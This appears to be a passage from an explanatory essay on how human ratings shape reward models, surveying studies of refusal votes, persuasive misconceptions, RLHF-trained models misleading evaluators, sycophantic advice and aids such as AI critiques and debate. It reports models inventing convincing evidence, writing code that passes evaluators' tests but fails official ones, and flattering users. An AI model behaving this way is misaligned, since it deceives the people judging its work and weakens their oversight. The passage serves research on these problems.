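Votes against refusals differ from missed factual errors because more careful reading would not change them. Movva and colleagues found that the refusals in the examples they examined were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, and that the winning answer often contained the unsafe material. The voters got what they asked for, and the objection to their choice is that it could harm other people.

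The sustainability result shows how reasonable judgments can mislead a reward model. Sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions where it came up, and Community Alignment's participants probably weren't hostile to the environment, since three quarters described themselves as left-leaning or centrist. A reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability, even in an answer to someone asking how to travel with lower emissions.

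### Convincing people of wrong answers

People sometimes prefer a false answer because it is well argued. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and asked crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, to choose between a convincing argument for the misconception and a correction with an explanation. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. They were judging someone else's mistaken belief, so they had no personal reason to want an answer that agreed with it.

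The researchers also tested selection directly. They told a model to agree with the misconceptions, had it write 4,096 answers to each, and let the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the winning answer was truthful about 25% of the time. A perfect judge would have found a truthful answer among the same 4,096 about 75% of the time. When a truthful answer was available, the reward model failed to pick one roughly two thirds of the time, though it still did better than a random pick.

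Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens to people's judgment when a model trains for approval. They used two tasks with known answers:

- **Reading.** A model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) by picking one of two options and arguing for it. People had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right.
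- **Programming.** A model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. People had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could write their own tests and run them.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew the programming language well. They were paid more for correct decisions. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This roughly matched how people had checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

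The models' true accuracy barely changed, but people approved of their answers more often and made more mistakes in judging them. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
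| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes for reading both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

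Before training, the reading model often argued for one option and then switched to the other, which made its wrong answers easier to spot. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, but the programs had also become good at passing simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

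However, the reading results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the model saw only the beginning of each passage during training. They estimate that this was too little to answer about 88% of the questions. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. The reading model therefore had almost no way to learn the right answers and could improve mainly by sounding right.

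Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model, giving both models the full passages, using a newer language model and having it reason before answering. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that it was learning to persuade instead. However, they repeated only one of the three setups and did not test people again. The original researchers reply that they hid the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

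This criticism doesn't overturn the evidence about people. Capable evaluators, paid to be right, accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers when the arguments for them were good enough. It is still uncertain how often ordinary training produces such arguments. It seems most likely to do so when whoever gives the reward can't see the information that would settle the question. The programming result comes from that kind of situation and has fewer technical flaws, although about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

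### Flattering advice

A faulty program eventually fails, but someone who follows bad advice about a quarrel with a friend may never find out it was bad, because they don't see how the conversation would have gone otherwise.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice of this kind in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases on average.

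They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in such a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a supportive or a critical chatbot. Compared with those who talked to the critical chatbot, people who talked to the supportive one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Across the experiments, people rated supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the supportive AI more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

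So ratings would reward the advice that made people less willing to repair a relationship. That advice may not have been bad in every case. The Reddit posters had a community verdict against them, but some participants in the third experiment may have had nothing to apologize for in their own conflicts. Cheng and colleagues also left out a neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as support. Without one, some of the difference could come from people disliking criticism, or apologizing because a chatbot had told them off.

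OpenAI encountered this problem in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this had weakened the signal keeping flattery in check. In a trial before the release, users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no test yet measured what they had noticed, and OpenAI relied on the measurements it had.

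Information about the user can lead to flattery, as human ratings can. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that they agreed when they shouldn't have more often, by 7 percentage points, if a description of the user came directly before the user's message. An assistant that has a description of the traveler may therefore be more likely to please the traveler instead of pointing out that the connection is too short.

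### Helping people judge

One remedy is to have another AI point out flaws before the person decides. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people given AI-written critiques of summaries noticed about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that human writers had made misleading on purpose. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those written by people 63% of the time. But the model also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the model reported fewer false bugs than it did alone, so it was still useful to have a person check its critiques.

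In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the same collection of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. The judges could not read the passage, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the options. An earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues, with short written debates, found no benefit. The format clearly matters, and verified quotations probably help a good deal, since the reading model misled people partly by inventing evidence.

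Researchers have rarely tested these aids against the kind of error that training for approval produces. Wen and colleagues note that Saunders's team tested subtle, misleading errors but most others haven't. The models in all these experiments are also long out of date. Better models can write better critiques and also hide their errors better, and we can't tell from the old results which ability has improved more.

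More time should help when people have something to check. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the official answers to the reading questions, so careful readers could evidently find them. But none of these experiments compared three minutes with thirty. More time is also of little use if people can't see the evidence. One of the reward models for the reading task learned from people who had unlimited time but could not read the whole passage. Training with that reward model increased evaluators' errors the most, though the cut-off passages may be part of the reason.

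Breaking an answer into parts that people can check is promising for similar reasons. In another 2024 experiment, Wen and several co-authors had a model divide solutions to programming problems into smaller pieces. Non-experts then solved a third more problems and worked about three times as fast. But a model trained on the checks themselves can learn to pass only those, as happened with the programs that passed every simple test. The traveler could check an itinerary's price, dates and number of stops and still miss the short connection.

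Developers can also correct the judgments afterwards. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which a refusal differed most clearly from an unsafe answer, and reversed the votes. A reward model trained on the original data picked the right answer to a benchmark's safety questions 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on the corrected data was right 46.2% of the time, and its scores on other subjects were not noticeably lower. Sharma and colleagues got a smaller improvement without changing any votes. They added a line from the user to each conversation, asking for truthful answers, and the reward model then picked truthful answers more often.

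In both cases, a written principle improved on what the reward model had learned from people's judgments. This works only if the principle is right, and the people who voted against the refusals had no influence over it.

### Questions without an answer key

The experiments with critiques, debate and breaking tasks into smaller pieces all used tasks where researchers could establish what was wrong with an answer. They don't show whether the same aids would help someone decide how to treat a friend, or which of two values matters more. A debate might make people consider both sides, or it might lead them to side with the better debater. Researchers can tell which happened with a reading question because they can look up the answer.

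Cheng and colleagues tested two simple measures on moral conflicts, and neither worked. Some participants read supportive or critical replies in a warm, human style, and others read them in a neutral, mechanical one. The style made no reliable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In another experiment, they told some people that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the AI less, but its support influenced them just as much.

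A critique might do better because it would change what people think about, not just how much they trust the source. The supportive replies were much less likely than the critical ones to mention the other person's point of view. A researcher could have participants read a supportive reply, add a short account of how the friend might see the quarrel, and ask which advice they now preferred. To tell whether this improved their judgment or only pushed it the other way, the researcher would also need to show some participants an equally persuasive defense of their own side, and ask everyone a few months later how things had turned out with the friend.
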